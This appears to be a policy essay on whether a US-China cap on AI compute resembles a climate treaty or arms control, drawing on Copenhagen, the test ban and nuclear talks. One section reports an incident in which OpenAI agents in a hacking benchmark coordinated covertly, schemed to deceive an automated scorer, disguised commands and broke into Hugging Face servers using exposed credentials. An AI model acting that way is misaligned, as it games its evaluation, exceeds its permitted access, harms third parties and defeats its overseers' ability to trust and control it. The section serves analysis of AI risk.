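A country's emissions equal its economic output multiplied by its emissions per unit of output. When an economy runs on coal, emissions per unit fall slowly, so a cap on emissions is close to a cap on output. A government that believes its rival wants to hold it back will see that an emissions cap could serve that purpose.

An emissions ceiling can constrain a country even if the agreement doesn't name it. Suppose the world emits 100 units, half from rich countries and half from poor ones, and governments agree to halve the total in forty years. If the rich countries promise to cut their half by 80 per cent, to 10, the poor countries have 40 left, a fifth less than before. An economy growing at 7 per cent a year would be fifteen times as large by then, so it would have to emit about 95 per cent less per unit of output.

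This arithmetic may explain China's position at the 2009 climate conference in Copenhagen. *Great-power politics, order transition, and climate governance* (Terhalle and Depledge, 2013) reports that China insisted on deleting several long-term goals from the final text, including some that applied only to developed countries. Those countries' goals would not have bound China directly, but combined with a world target, they would have implied a limit on its emissions. Before the conference, China had offered to cut its emissions per unit of output by 40 to 45 per cent from 2005 levels by 2020, a pledge that did not limit growth in output.

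Chinese officials argued that developed countries had caused most of the accumulated emissions and should act first. According to Terhalle and Depledge, they also feared a conspiracy by rich countries to slow China's development, a suspicion rooted in the "Century of Humiliation" that began with the Opium Wars. One Chinese delegate said the politics of the talks were "much more important" to China than the climate regime. Ma Xiajun, a Communist Party professor of strategic studies, said Copenhagen was mainly about leadership and the shape of a new world order.

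The development and security framings overlap here. Terhalle and Depledge think China's main aim was to protect its coal-based growth, which mattered partly because the Party's hold on power depended on it. A negotiator who said "You are limiting our growth" could therefore be complaining about both poverty and power.

China seems to have acted more out of concern for its own growth than out of solidarity with poorer countries. It alone demanded weaker references to a 1.5°C limit on warming, which the most vulnerable small island states had begged to keep. In the last hours of the talks, the United States agreed on terms with China and a few other large developing countries while the European Union and Russia waited outside.

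This evidence warrants some caution. The account of the deletions comes from Mark Lynas, a writer who attended with the delegation of the Maldives, one of those island states. Terhalle and Depledge also repeat a press report that China's Ministry of State Security led the negotiations. That is hard to reconcile with the background of the delegation's head, Xie Zhenhua, who came from the economic planning agency. Economic planners would probably defend growth whatever they thought of American power.

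American motives were mixed as well. Roberts describes the United States at Copenhagen as insecure about its decline relative to China, and the Hudson Institute's *Plan B* calls the growing rivalry between the two countries central to the lack of action there. Each government also made its commitments conditional on the other's. Terhalle and Depledge suspect that the stalemate suited both.

### Agreement without a settlement of the rivalry

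Terhalle and Depledge expected only piecemeal progress until the great powers struck a wider bargain about the world order. No such bargain came, yet the United States and China both joined the Paris Agreement two years later. Ferguson (2024), in *Realpolitik in the Anthropocene*, attributes the agreement's success to its design. Each state chooses its own policy, so none has to accept a burden set by another country. This allows governments that want the shared benefit to join, as well as those that watch their rivals. Terhalle and Depledge could fairly reply that self-chosen pledges are piecemeal progress. Rivalry did not prevent an agreement, but it seems to have pushed governments towards a weaker one.

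Later events offer a better test of how much China minds American free-riding. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a second American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Withdrawal from the Paris Agreement*, 2025). The administration has since announced that it will also leave the underlying UN convention (Gupta, *As Washington Steps Back, Who Will Carry the World's Climate Burden?*, 2026). If China were preoccupied with the gap with the United States, it should have held back its own cuts, but it added its new emissions target in November 2025. The target is modest, so this shows only that the American withdrawal did not stop China from making a small further commitment.

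Survey experiments provide similar evidence. *Unilateral or reciprocal climate policy?* found strong support among Chinese citizens for climate policy that does not depend on what other countries do. By contrast, *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War*, an experiment run during the trade war between China and the United States, found that when both sides gain, people want their own country to gain more. The two surveys used different questions, and public opinion does not set Beijing's policy. But the results suggest that people can compete over one subject without competing over another, as we would expect from Powell's account of relative gains.

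### What cleaner technology can do and better algorithms cannot

Carbon dioxide is an unwanted by-product, and emitting more of it than an enemy gives a military no advantage. Emissions and military strength have often risen together because coal powers the steelworks and shipyards behind a navy, but a shipyard can run on electricity from other sources. Governments made an exception where a limit might have directly constrained armed force. A decision adopted alongside the Kyoto Protocol excluded emissions from multilateral military operations under the UN Charter from national totals.

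A country's emissions cuts also help its rival. The Kyoto Protocol could come into force without the United States, which had produced 36 per cent of the industrialised countries' 1990 emissions, because the remaining parties still benefited from one another's cuts. If the United States withdrew from a compute cap with China, continued Chinese restraint would mostly increase the American lead. Some benefit would remain if fewer dangerous systems existed, but China would lose ground to the United States.

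More efficient algorithms produce the same capability with fewer operations, but they don't help a compute cap the way cleaner technology helps a climate treaty. In simplified terms, emissions equal output multiplied by emissions per unit of output, and capability equals compute multiplied by capability per unit of compute. A climate treaty limits emissions, the harmful quantity itself, so cleaner technology lets output grow within the limit. A compute cap limits only an input, so more efficient algorithms let capability, the source of the danger, grow within the cap.

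Suppose algorithms double in efficiency every year. After three years, a training run capped at 10^26 FLOP would achieve what once took 8 × 10^26. Models trained under the cap would gain dangerous abilities as well as useful ones. A treaty limiting tonnes of coal would have the same problem if engineers found a way to get twice the heat and twice the carbon dioxide from each tonne. Negotiators could tighten the cap each year to compensate, but they would have to agree on how fast algorithms were improving, and each laboratory would have good reason to keep its best methods secret.

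Efficiency could still make a cap easier to accept, particularly for a country short of chips, but it would do so by weakening the cap. A closer equivalent to the solar panel would be a technology that supplied AI's economic benefits without its dangerous abilities, such as narrow systems for reading medical scans or forecasting electricity demand. These might replace some of the growth lost to a cap, but a defence ministry would not see them as a replacement for what it had given up.

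### What China's climate reversal can teach

Some people who once wrote China off on climate now warn against doing so again. According to climatexai, many campaigners saw China as a delayer or a wrecker after it refused binding targets and contributed to the collapse of the Copenhagen talks. A decade and a half later, China makes over 80 per cent of the world's solar panels and installs more renewable capacity than all other countries combined. climatexai suggests that people now dismiss China in the same way when they argue about AI, and that talk of an arms race may suit American laboratories that would rather avoid strict rules at home.

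This is persuasive as a warning about prediction. An observer in 2010 who inferred China's permanent interests from its conduct at Copenhagen would have been badly wrong. Likewise, if China refused a limit on AI today, that would be weak evidence about what it would accept after its circumstances changed.

The reversal is less informative about whether China would accept a loss of power, because China did not have to accept one. Its emissions kept growing for years after Copenhagen, and clean technology gave it a new source of influence. Kennard and Melnick (2025), in *Divergent Decarbonization*, argue that control of green supply chains will let China pressure countries that depend on its exports by threatening to withhold goods or offering them on easier terms. They also measured how far the share prices of listed solar, wind, battery and electric-vehicle companies moved beyond what the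 wider market would predict after Donald Trump's election in November 2024. Chinese companies gained, while American ones generally lost. Investors apparently expected Chinese industry to profit from an American retreat. Share prices measure expected profit, so the link to political leverage is Kennard and Melnick's own argument.

Rivalry has entered climate policy through clean energy manufacturing. The Kleinman Center's *Climate Action in the Age of Great Power Rivalry* warns of protectionist policies on clean energy technology, which could make cutting emissions more expensive, but it also says competition could bring more investment. A race between the United States and China to sell the cheapest solar panels would lower global emissions, whereas a race to build the most capable AI would probably increase the shared danger.

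A comparable reversal on AI would require restraint to benefit China. That might happen if China led in the equipment for verifying a cap, or if Beijing became convinced that it could lose control of the systems it was building. climatexai cites China's participation in multilateral forums, the concern for safety in its revised governance framework and its support for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The first two are at least compatible with accepting limits. Open-weight models spread capability to more users and put no ceiling on compute, so China's support for them is better evidence of an interest in access to AI than in restraint.

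China also had time to reverse its position on climate. Because warming builds up over decades, China could change course fifteen years after Copenhagen and still prevent a great deal of harm. By contrast, a pause between the two AI rivals lasts less than nineteen months in Gan's baseline.

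## How much of what compute buys is advantage, and how much is shared danger?

Gan's model assigns a value to control over advanced AI, but compute has other uses. The same chips can run a factory's software, help an army break into a network, or host AI agents that their developers fail to contain. A cap would limit all of these uses at once, so China's view of it should depend on which use Beijing thinks it is giving up.

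### Economic growth

Chinese factories use a lot of AI that has little to do with the most advanced models. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, China operates roughly 2 million industrial robots and installed about 295,000 in 2024, while the United States installed about 34,000. Small AI applications that need far less compute than the large Western chatbots will control or assist these robots. China's industry ministry estimated that more than 60 per cent of the country's large manufacturers would have combined AI with production in some way by the end of 2025. These are counts of machines and adopters, so they don't measure how much more the factories produce.

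A welding robot in Shenyang might take some customers from a factory in Ohio, but it does the factory no other harm. If a compute cap stopped China from running the robot, the loss would resemble that of closing a coal plant, and China could reasonably ask for compensation or more time. A limit on the largest training runs would barely affect welding software, but a tight cap on all of China's chips would eventually affect it substantially.

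The United States also spends on AI for ordinary science. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House committee that more than 15 federal agencies had committed over $5 billion to AI-driven research, according to *US pushes AI science race against China* (2026). The agriculture and health departments are among them, and a better crop or drug would probably reach Chinese farmers and patients too. Yet Kratsios defended the programme by appealing to America's "technological dominance", and Republican members called it essential for staying ahead of China. The research could help the United States stay ahead, because a larger economy can pay for a larger army, but that effect takes years, and economic growth powered by coal had it too.

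### Advantage over a rival

Military use is more direct. Secretary Pete Hegseth set out to accelerate "America's Military AI Dominance" in a strategy memo that the Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense, issued on 9 January. The plan includes seven priority projects and more compute, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Hegseth also ordered that troops get the newest frontier models within 30 days of their public release, GovCIO Media reports in *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, and the memo was partly a response to China's military build-up. Annett and Giordano describe plans to put commercial language models such as Grok on both classified and unclassified military networks. All of this is evidence of intent, not proof that a model has given American forces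 an edge in combat.

The capability is easier to document in cyber operations. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) warns that AI models can find unknown software flaws, write working attacks and carry out complex operations with little human help. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that treats the strongest models largely as a cybersecurity issue. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of models' cyber abilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

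Even a month's lead in AI capability can be worth having, although the rival soon catches up. Whoever gets a strong model first can use that time to repair the security flaws the model finds or to exploit them in an attack.

Compute can also speed up AI research itself. Rendall and colleagues describe the crucial role of coding agents, AI systems that write and test software, as arguably an early stage of self-reinforcing progress. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, August 2026) illustrates the scale of such work. The investigators had AI agents read more than a thousand very long records, and used roughly $400,000 worth of model access in six days on site. They found the agents' judgement poor, but thought the job would have been completely infeasible in that time without them. A laboratory can use compute in the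 same way to design its next model, so a lead in chips may widen over time.

American leaders regularly describe AI as a lead they must keep. On 21 May 2026, Trump put off signing an AI order because he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China, and in the same remarks he praised AI for creating jobs (Mitchell 2026, *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats*). The order he signed twelve days later names "our global AI dominance" as an aim and bars the use of its frontier-model provisions to create mandatory licensing. In July he said that whoever wins the AI race "is probably going to win" (Asia Times 2026).

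Congress mostly wants to keep the US lead in AI. *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) describes support for this from both parties at a June hearing, and Representative John Moolenaar has called a "decisive lead" essential, according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*. Trump calls the present lead very substantial. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, put it at only six to nine months, according to *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026).

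Some of this is salesmanship. Sacks was arguing against regulation, and Rendall and colleagues cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that American actors created almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. But even an exaggerated story affects how Chinese officials would view a compute cap. If a government that has so often promised to stay ahead proposed a freeze, they would have good reason to suspect that it was trying to preserve its lead.

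### The Hugging Face break-in

The strongest recent evidence of shared danger comes from a test that went wrong. In early July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. The agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. ExploitGym's developers estimate that about 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible because the specified flaw cannot be exploited.

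OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation. But on 8 July one of them set up a message board inside a shared store of software packages, and about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flags. They held back from submitting the flags because they believed an automated scorer would read their records and fail them for using the wrong method.

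So the agents looked for ways to deceive the scorer. They hoped to learn how it worked from data held by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and by the next afternoon agents were running their own code on the company's servers. About 700 agents joined the attack. OpenAI had never implemented the check they were trying to defeat.

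The agents knew that the attack was outside their task and unethical. Of 533 agents already active on the message board, more than 90 per cent quickly joined anyway. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. In about 7 per cent of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents had disguised some of the commands they ran. A serious loss of control would probably involve these abilities and habits, which appeared without anyone asking for them.

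The evidence for a catastrophe is much weaker. The agents seem to have been trying to get a passing score, not power or survival. In the reasoning the investigators read, agents that discussed altering their records were trying to fool the scorer, not people, and the disguised commands were small tests. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply on 12 July, after many runs ended for reasons the investigators could not establish. To test the agents' cyber skills, OpenAI had also switched off filters that would probably have blocked many of their actions.

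The investigation also had limits. It did not cover whether the agents would have done worse harm in other circumstances or whether they were part of a wider pattern. About 5 per cent of the attackers were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model the investigators used to analyse the records, and they could not rule out that it misled them. There are signs of a wider pattern, however. OpenAI has reported that agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May and compromised its own systems after 13 July, and similar boards have appeared in incidents with other companies' agents. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that, in her personal view, the incident was a major warning shot and might be the last one.

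The break-in is good evidence that a leading developer can lose control of its agents for days, but we can't estimate from it how likely such a loss is to become permanent. It also supports one step in the argument for catastrophic risk, that AI systems can do harm without being hostile. Rendall and colleagues worry most about systems that harm people as a by-product of pursuing some other goal, and the agents attacked Hugging Face as a by-product of trying to pass a test.

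OpenAI ran the test, but much of the harm fell on Hugging Face and on a customer of the cloud company Modal whose rented machine the agents used without permission. The incident was therefore an externality, but not one that every country shared, because a break-in at an American company does China very little harm. Only a very large AI accident would threaten everyone, so a government could treat the shared danger as remote and its rival's advantage as immediate.

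The danger also does not add up as emissions do. Rendall and colleagues warn that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome. Suppose a careful developer has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless one has an independent 20 per cent chance. The combined risk is 21.6 per cent. It falls only to 20 per cent if the careful developer stops, but to 2 per cent if the careless one does. A cap that halves the world's compute could therefore reduce the risk greatly or hardly at all, depending on whose compute it removes. Each government is likely to think that the careless developers are in the other country.

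The attack that alarmed the investigators is also evidence of advantage. A state that could direct 700 agents to find credentials and take over servers within two days would have a weapon useful to its intelligence agencies.

### Why inspectors cannot separate the uses

An ideal cap would limit only the dangerous and military uses of compute. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe (2023) explain why this is difficult. They compared 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons, almost all of which also have civilian uses. For each technology, they considered how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use, and how widely armies and the economy use it.

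Inspectors need more access to catch cheating when a technology's civilian and military uses look alike. If the technology is also used throughout the economy and the armed forces, that access exposes secrets unrelated to the treaty. States have managed each of these problems when it arose without the other. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so the nuclear non-proliferation treaty depends on intrusive inspections. Governments accept them partly because nuclear plants are separate from other industries and the armed forces, so inspectors learn little about anything else. Ships were widely used in the 1920s, but a battleship's guns and armour were easy to recognise. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 could limit warships without inspections because each government relied on its own intelligence.

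Agreements almost never emerged where military and civilian uses were hard to tell apart and inspection would reveal too much about other systems. In the late 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons. Soviet negotiators wanted it to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that the shuttle was a civilian vehicle but struggled to find a way to prove it. By 1984 the Reagan administration was arguing that close inspection would reveal too much about other American space systems, and later talks also failed over verification.

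Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to belong in the same category as anti-satellite weapons. Hegseth's 30-day rule makes the comparison closer, because American forces could be using a model in April that a company released to hospitals and banks in March. A foreign inspector in the company's data centre would then be looking at part of the American military. Converting a data centre to military use is also much faster than converting a shipyard, since a technician can load a different model onto the same chips in minutes or hours.

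But their evidence does not settle the question for a compute cap. They left components such as microprocessors out of their comparison, and inspectors enforcing a limit on total chips would not need to tell military use from civilian use. They could just count the hardware, much as the naval treaties counted tonnage. They would still have to find hidden chips, which are easier to conceal than battleships because they are far smaller.

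A simple count has a different drawback, because each government would decide which of its own users lose compute. Suppose a country has 100 units of compute, with 10 in military use and 90 in civilian use, and a treaty caps it at 70. If the government protects military use, civilian use falls from 90 to 60, a cut of one third. A cap meant to limit advantage would then mostly limit growth. This makes the development argument stronger than a purely military view of compute would suggest, because Chinese factories and hospitals could bear most of the cuts under a bargain about power.

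Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments might do better to regulate behaviour than capability. The United States and China could agree, for example, not to attack each other's power grids, and judge compliance by whether attacks occur. They acknowledge that a state could then respond only after the damage. Waiting until then may be tolerable for a cyberattack whose damage engineers can repair, but responding would be useless after a loss of control that nobody could reverse.

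### What would the winner of an AI race get?

How closely a cap resembles arms control also depends on how much a lead is worth, which people who study AI disagree about. Rendall and colleagues discuss the case for a decisive lead that the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner made in 2024. He wanted the United States to compete fiercely for superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. He argued that a healthy lead would let the country use part of that lead to work on safety, then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength. Those who expect a decisive lead think that AI could rapidly improve AI until one state far outclassed its rivals. That state might then be able to neutralise a rival's nuclear weapons by finding its submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by building a missile defence without gaps.

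If that is right, a compute cap is arms control with unusually high stakes, because Sacks's six to nine months could decide the contest and a freeze would probably determine the winner. The Soviet Union rejected the closest precedent, the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, reports the view that it did so because the plan seemed designed to preserve American dominance.

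The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome a nuclear state's countermeasures. Aschenbrenner's plan also assumes a lot about a nuclear-armed China. According to Rendall and colleagues, it depends on China not attacking before the United States succeeds, and then either giving way or being defeated with acceptable losses.

Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, argues that a general-purpose technology brings power to the country that spreads it most widely through its economy, not necessarily the one that invents it. The host of a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, made a similar point, doubting that anyone "won the electricity race". Brookings judges that the United States leads in software for advanced AI agents and China leads in physical AI, which works in robots and other machines. Even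 some American hawks allow that the race may have no end. Two congressmen spoke in June of an "indefinite race", though they still wanted to win it, according to *U.S. In ‘Indefinite’ AI Race With China, Congressmen Say* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026).

On this view, a cap on the largest training runs would reduce China's power relatively little, and negotiators could treat it more like a climate measure by compensating whoever lost growth. But a low ceiling on all of a country's compute would slow the spread of AI through its economy, which is the source of power Ding emphasises. The diffusion argument therefore implies that rivalry over a compute cap would centre on the total stock of chips rather than the frontier model, and on the next few decades rather than the next few months.

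The evidence from 2026 seems to support both arguments, for different uses. Electricity had to reach thousands of factories before it changed the balance of power, but an AI model that finds software flaws can help an intelligence agency as soon as one team has it. A lead in frontier models therefore matters for cyber operations, although the advantage may fade as defenders repair their systems. China's use of robots is probably a better indicator of its economic strength than a six-month gap between American and Chinese chatbots.

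Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence could end without a winner. Racing would leave less time for safety research, encourage secrecy and make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety. If racing leads to a system that nobody can control, a cap would protect both countries from the same harm, as a climate treaty does.

Rivalry can still outweigh shared danger. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were to fall behind. Under Gan's formulas, with the other illustrative values at their baseline, breaking out of a pause remains more attractive than keeping to it until the chance that a breakout ends in catastrophe reaches 34 per cent. An official who put the risk at 25 per cent would regard AI as terribly dangerous and still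 have a reason to cheat. Above 34 per cent the temptation disappears, and the problem becomes easier than the climate game, in which a country always gains by free-riding.

Both governments would have to believe in a risk of that size, and the Hugging Face break-in is not enough to show that it exists. According to Hatz's review, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the nuclear non-proliferation treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. They think a broad AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers reach a similar understanding of what they would gain from restraint.

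## How has China treated arms limits in which it was behind?

If a compute cap is more like an arms limit than a climate treaty, China's record on arms limits should be a better guide to what it would sign than its record on climate. China has been behind the United States in nuclear weapons during every nuclear negotiation that concerned them both, and it is now behind in compute.

Japan's experience is the usual warning against fixing one country's share below its rivals'. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five powers limited the total tonnage of their capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that dominated naval war. The United States, Britain and Japan agreed to a ratio of 5:5:3, which gave Japan 315,000 tons and the other two 525,000 each. Japan had wanted 70 per cent of the American figure but accepted 60 after the Americans and British promised not to build new fortifications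 across much of the western Pacific. Japan was therefore compensated for its smaller fleet with greater safety from attack rather than money. Many Japanese naval officers still resented the ratio. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would end the treaty, and it left the next naval conference when the other powers refused it equality.

R Street's *AI Dialogue with China*, a think-tank commentary, uses this history to argue that the United States should talk to China about AI but not sign any agreement, because a country that honours a limit loses ground to one that abandons it. Leaving an AI agreement would also be quicker. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends only four months' notice for leaving a cap on training compute, partly because one developer has already built a frontier data centre in about that time.

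Japan signed an unequal ratio and later rejected it. China has never signed one.

### The test ban of 1996

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, negotiated in Geneva between January 1994 and August 1996, forbids every nuclear explosion. The same rule affected the two countries unequally because the United States had carried out more than a thousand tests, while China had carried out 45 by the time it stopped (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). A laboratory with a thousand test results can check its computer simulations against them and keep improving its designs without new explosions. *Implications of a Comprehensive Test Ban for China's Security Policy*, a Stanford University paper, concludes that a ban would constrain China's programme more than those of the other nuclear states. The paper lists security measures that would ease China's concerns, none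 of which would bring it money: deeper cuts by the largest nuclear powers, a promise by every nuclear state not to use the weapons first, and continued limits on missile defence.

The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, but China went on testing once or twice a year while the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) was being negotiated, as Johnson (2013) recounts in *Embedding the CTBT in norms law and practice*. *Unfinished Business*, a history of the talks from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes new tests by both China and France after a 1995 conference. China held its last announced test on 29 July 1996 and declared a moratorium. It signed the treaty on 24 September, the second country to do so after the United States, as China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs still points out. Neither country has ratified it.

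Chinese negotiators also made a development argument. For most of the talks they wanted an exemption for "peaceful nuclear explosions", which engineers had once proposed for digging canals and releasing natural gas. They said that a developing country with a huge population and limited energy could not give up a promising technology forever. In June 1996 they dropped the demand in exchange for a clause that lets a later review conference reconsider the question. They may have accepted so little because the technology had little value, or because the exemption had been a bargaining chip from the start.

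The treaty limited how far China could improve its warheads but not how many it could build, so China could accept the ban and still enlarge its arsenal.

### Why China signed

Power alone does not easily explain why China signed, because the rule hurt China more than its rivals and nobody had forced China to accept it.

*Social States* (Johnston, 2007) examines China's behaviour in security institutions between 1980 and 2000, including the test-ban talks. Alastair Iain Johnston, a Harvard political scientist, describes three social processes. Officials new to an institution copy what others do there. Some are persuaded to change their minds. Governments also seek approval and avoid shame, even when neither brings any material reward. Johnston relies mainly on this last process to explain why China signed the test ban. China wanted others to see it as a responsible major power, and by 1996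 a refusal would have left it conspicuously alone among the five recognised nuclear states.

The theory is hard to test. In *Challenging the Predominant Modes of Thought*, a student's review of the book, Olson (2012) notes that Johnston relied largely on anonymous interviews with Chinese, American and Canadian officials between 1996 and 2001. Officials explaining a decision may prefer to say that their country acted responsibly. Olson also doubts that researchers can collect enough evidence to show that social contact changed China's behaviour, because its security policy is secretive.

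Johnston himself mentions a possible counterexample, China's refusal to sign the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. The treaty had strong public support and moral pressure behind it. But the United States and Russia also stayed out, so the case may show that China cares more about the opinion of other large military powers than about that of the world at large.

Other explanations for why China signed the test ban rely on material interests. *Chinese nuclear threat is real*, a 1999 opinion article in The Japan Times, mentions Japan's partial suspension of aid. Japan froze grants in 1995, but China tested twice more in 1996. The article says China signed because it expected a technical breakthrough that would make further tests unnecessary. It cites an American press report that the US defence secretary, William Perry, had offered China technology for simulating nuclear tests on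 computers if it signed. This is thin evidence for a bargain, but if the report was right, American officials once considered compensating a trailing power with the means to keep improving its weapons, much as a compute treaty might compensate China with chips.

Concern for its standing probably explains better than military need why China signed a treaty that constrained it more than any other country. Military need is probably the better explanation for the timing, since China finished a series of tests two months before it signed.

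The United States and China now dispute whether China has kept to the ban. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, accused China of a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and of preparing for others. China called the charge groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests, as President Trump had promised the previous October. According to Liang, the treaty organisation's sensors recorded two very small tremors twelve seconds apart on the day of the alleged test, but the system can reliably detect only explosions equal to about 500 tons of TNT or more. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. The treaty provides other ways to investigate small explosions, but states can't use them until it enters into force, which requires both American and Chinese ratification.

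### A ban on making bomb material

China has been more cautious about a proposed treaty to stop the production of fissile material, the highly enriched uranium and plutonium used in nuclear weapons. The United States and Russia made far more of this material during the Cold War than China did, so a treaty that banned only new production and left existing stocks untouched would preserve their lead.

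China supports, in principle, a treaty banning the production of fissile material for nuclear weapons. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from the State Council Information Office, says the treaty should be multilateral, non-discriminatory and open to international verification, and that all the important countries should take part. It also says that only the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva may negotiate the treaty, as part of a "comprehensive and balanced" programme of work. The conference decides by consensus, so any member can stop the talks, and Pakistan has done so for years.

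Support on these terms has not required China to give up anything so far. The United States, Russia, Britain and France have announced that they no longer produce fissile material for weapons, but China has made no such announcement. It may simply value secrecy, but it has also kept the option of producing more while its arsenal grows. The contrast with the test ban suggests that, until a text is ready to sign, China's stated support for a limit is a poor guide to whether it will accept it.

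### The request for three-way nuclear talks

The New START treaty, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. In 2020 the first Trump administration wanted any successor to include China. The United States and Russia then had about 6,000 warheads each, including retired ones, and China had roughly 300, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Russian Arms Control Working Groups Meet*.

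On 8 July 2020, Fu Cong, the head of arms control at China's foreign ministry, said that if the United States came down to China's level, China would be "happy to participate the next day". He added that everyone knew this would not happen. The State Department replied that it welcomed China's commitment to negotiate. Chinese spokesman Zhao Lijian compared this response to a bright person playing dumb and repeated that China opposed three-way talks.

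Fu was refusing, but his condition is still informative because he asked for equality, not for payment, technology or extra time. Equality at China's level would have required the United States to give up about 95 per cent of its warheads. Equal limits near the American level would have been just as unwelcome in Washington. Robert Gates, a former US defence secretary, pointed out that such a treaty would authorise China to build far more weapons than it had. The only other option was an unequal limit, which would have given China a much smaller share than Japan accepted in 1922.

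Some experts thought China should have been more open to talks. Li Bin, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argued that China should consider joining a treaty that counted total arsenals instead of deployed weapons, because it would show that the United States and Russia were serious about disarmament. The Arms Control Association's *China's Stance on Nuclear Arms Control and New START* also reports that Gregory Kulacki, an American analyst, thought China lost a chance to lead on arms control by turning the proposal down.

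China's bargaining position has improved since then. In January 2026 it had about 620 warheads to America's 5,042 and Russia's 5,420, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates reported in Vesti.az's *Китай отверг предложение об участии в трехстороннем ядерном разоружении* (2026). The United States had about twenty warheads for each Chinese one in 2020 and about eight in 2026. A freeze in 2020 would have kept the ratio at about twenty to one. A country that is behind but catching up has good reason to postpone a limit, and this may explain China's refusal as well as any principle does.

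In 2025, China published its first white paper on arms control in twenty years. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China’s First White Paper on Arms Control*, warned that it would disappoint readers who wanted more openness about the country's arsenal. In the white paper, the government says that it keeps its forces at the minimum that national security requires and never joins an arms race. That is hard to reconcile with a doubling of the arsenal in six years, unless the minimum has risen. The government's complaints about American missile defences suggest a possible reason for a higher minimum, since China would need more missiles to be sure that some got through. The government also argues that openness about intentions matters more than openness about numbers. Revealing where weapons are is riskier for a country with a smaller force, and the same transparency problem would make data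 centres difficult to inspect.

On joining negotiations, the white paper says only that all nuclear states should take part "when conditions are ripe". It doesn't mention a ratio or a date.

### What changed in 2026

New START expired in February 2026. Trump turned down a Russian offer to keep observing the treaty's main limits, and his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called for a new era of arms control that included China (Arms Control Association, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?*, 2026). On 16 October, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said it was unfair, unreasonable and impossible to expect China to join disarmament talks at this stage. She also said that China's forces were not on the same scale as those of the United States and Russia (孟, *特朗普称美正就无核化问题与中俄磋商，中方回应*, 2026).

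Five weeks later, on 19 November, Xi Jinping hosted Trump and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, at the first summit between the leaders of the three countries. Their *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), published by Xinhua, commits them to "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. It does not limit any country's arsenal, and the leaders set no timetable for the dialogue, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

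Xi didn't repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The same morning, Trump told Fox News that when he asked China to stop building nuclear weapons, it responded that it would agree but wanted to know whether the United States would cut 2,000 of its own.

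If Trump described the exchange accurately, China has softened its terms considerably. Fu had asked for equality, whereas China would now accept a smaller arsenal than America's in exchange for a large American cut. A cut of 2,000 would leave the United States with about 3,040 warheads, almost five for each Chinese one if China stopped at 620.

There are good reasons to be cautious about this. Trump was speaking loosely in a television interview, and China has not confirmed the figure. China may have named a number it expected Trump to reject, as Fu did, and Trump did call deep cuts "a hard thing". Xi's omission of a familiar condition in one speech is weak evidence of a new policy. The five recognised nuclear powers have held a similar dialogue since 2010 without agreeing any limits.

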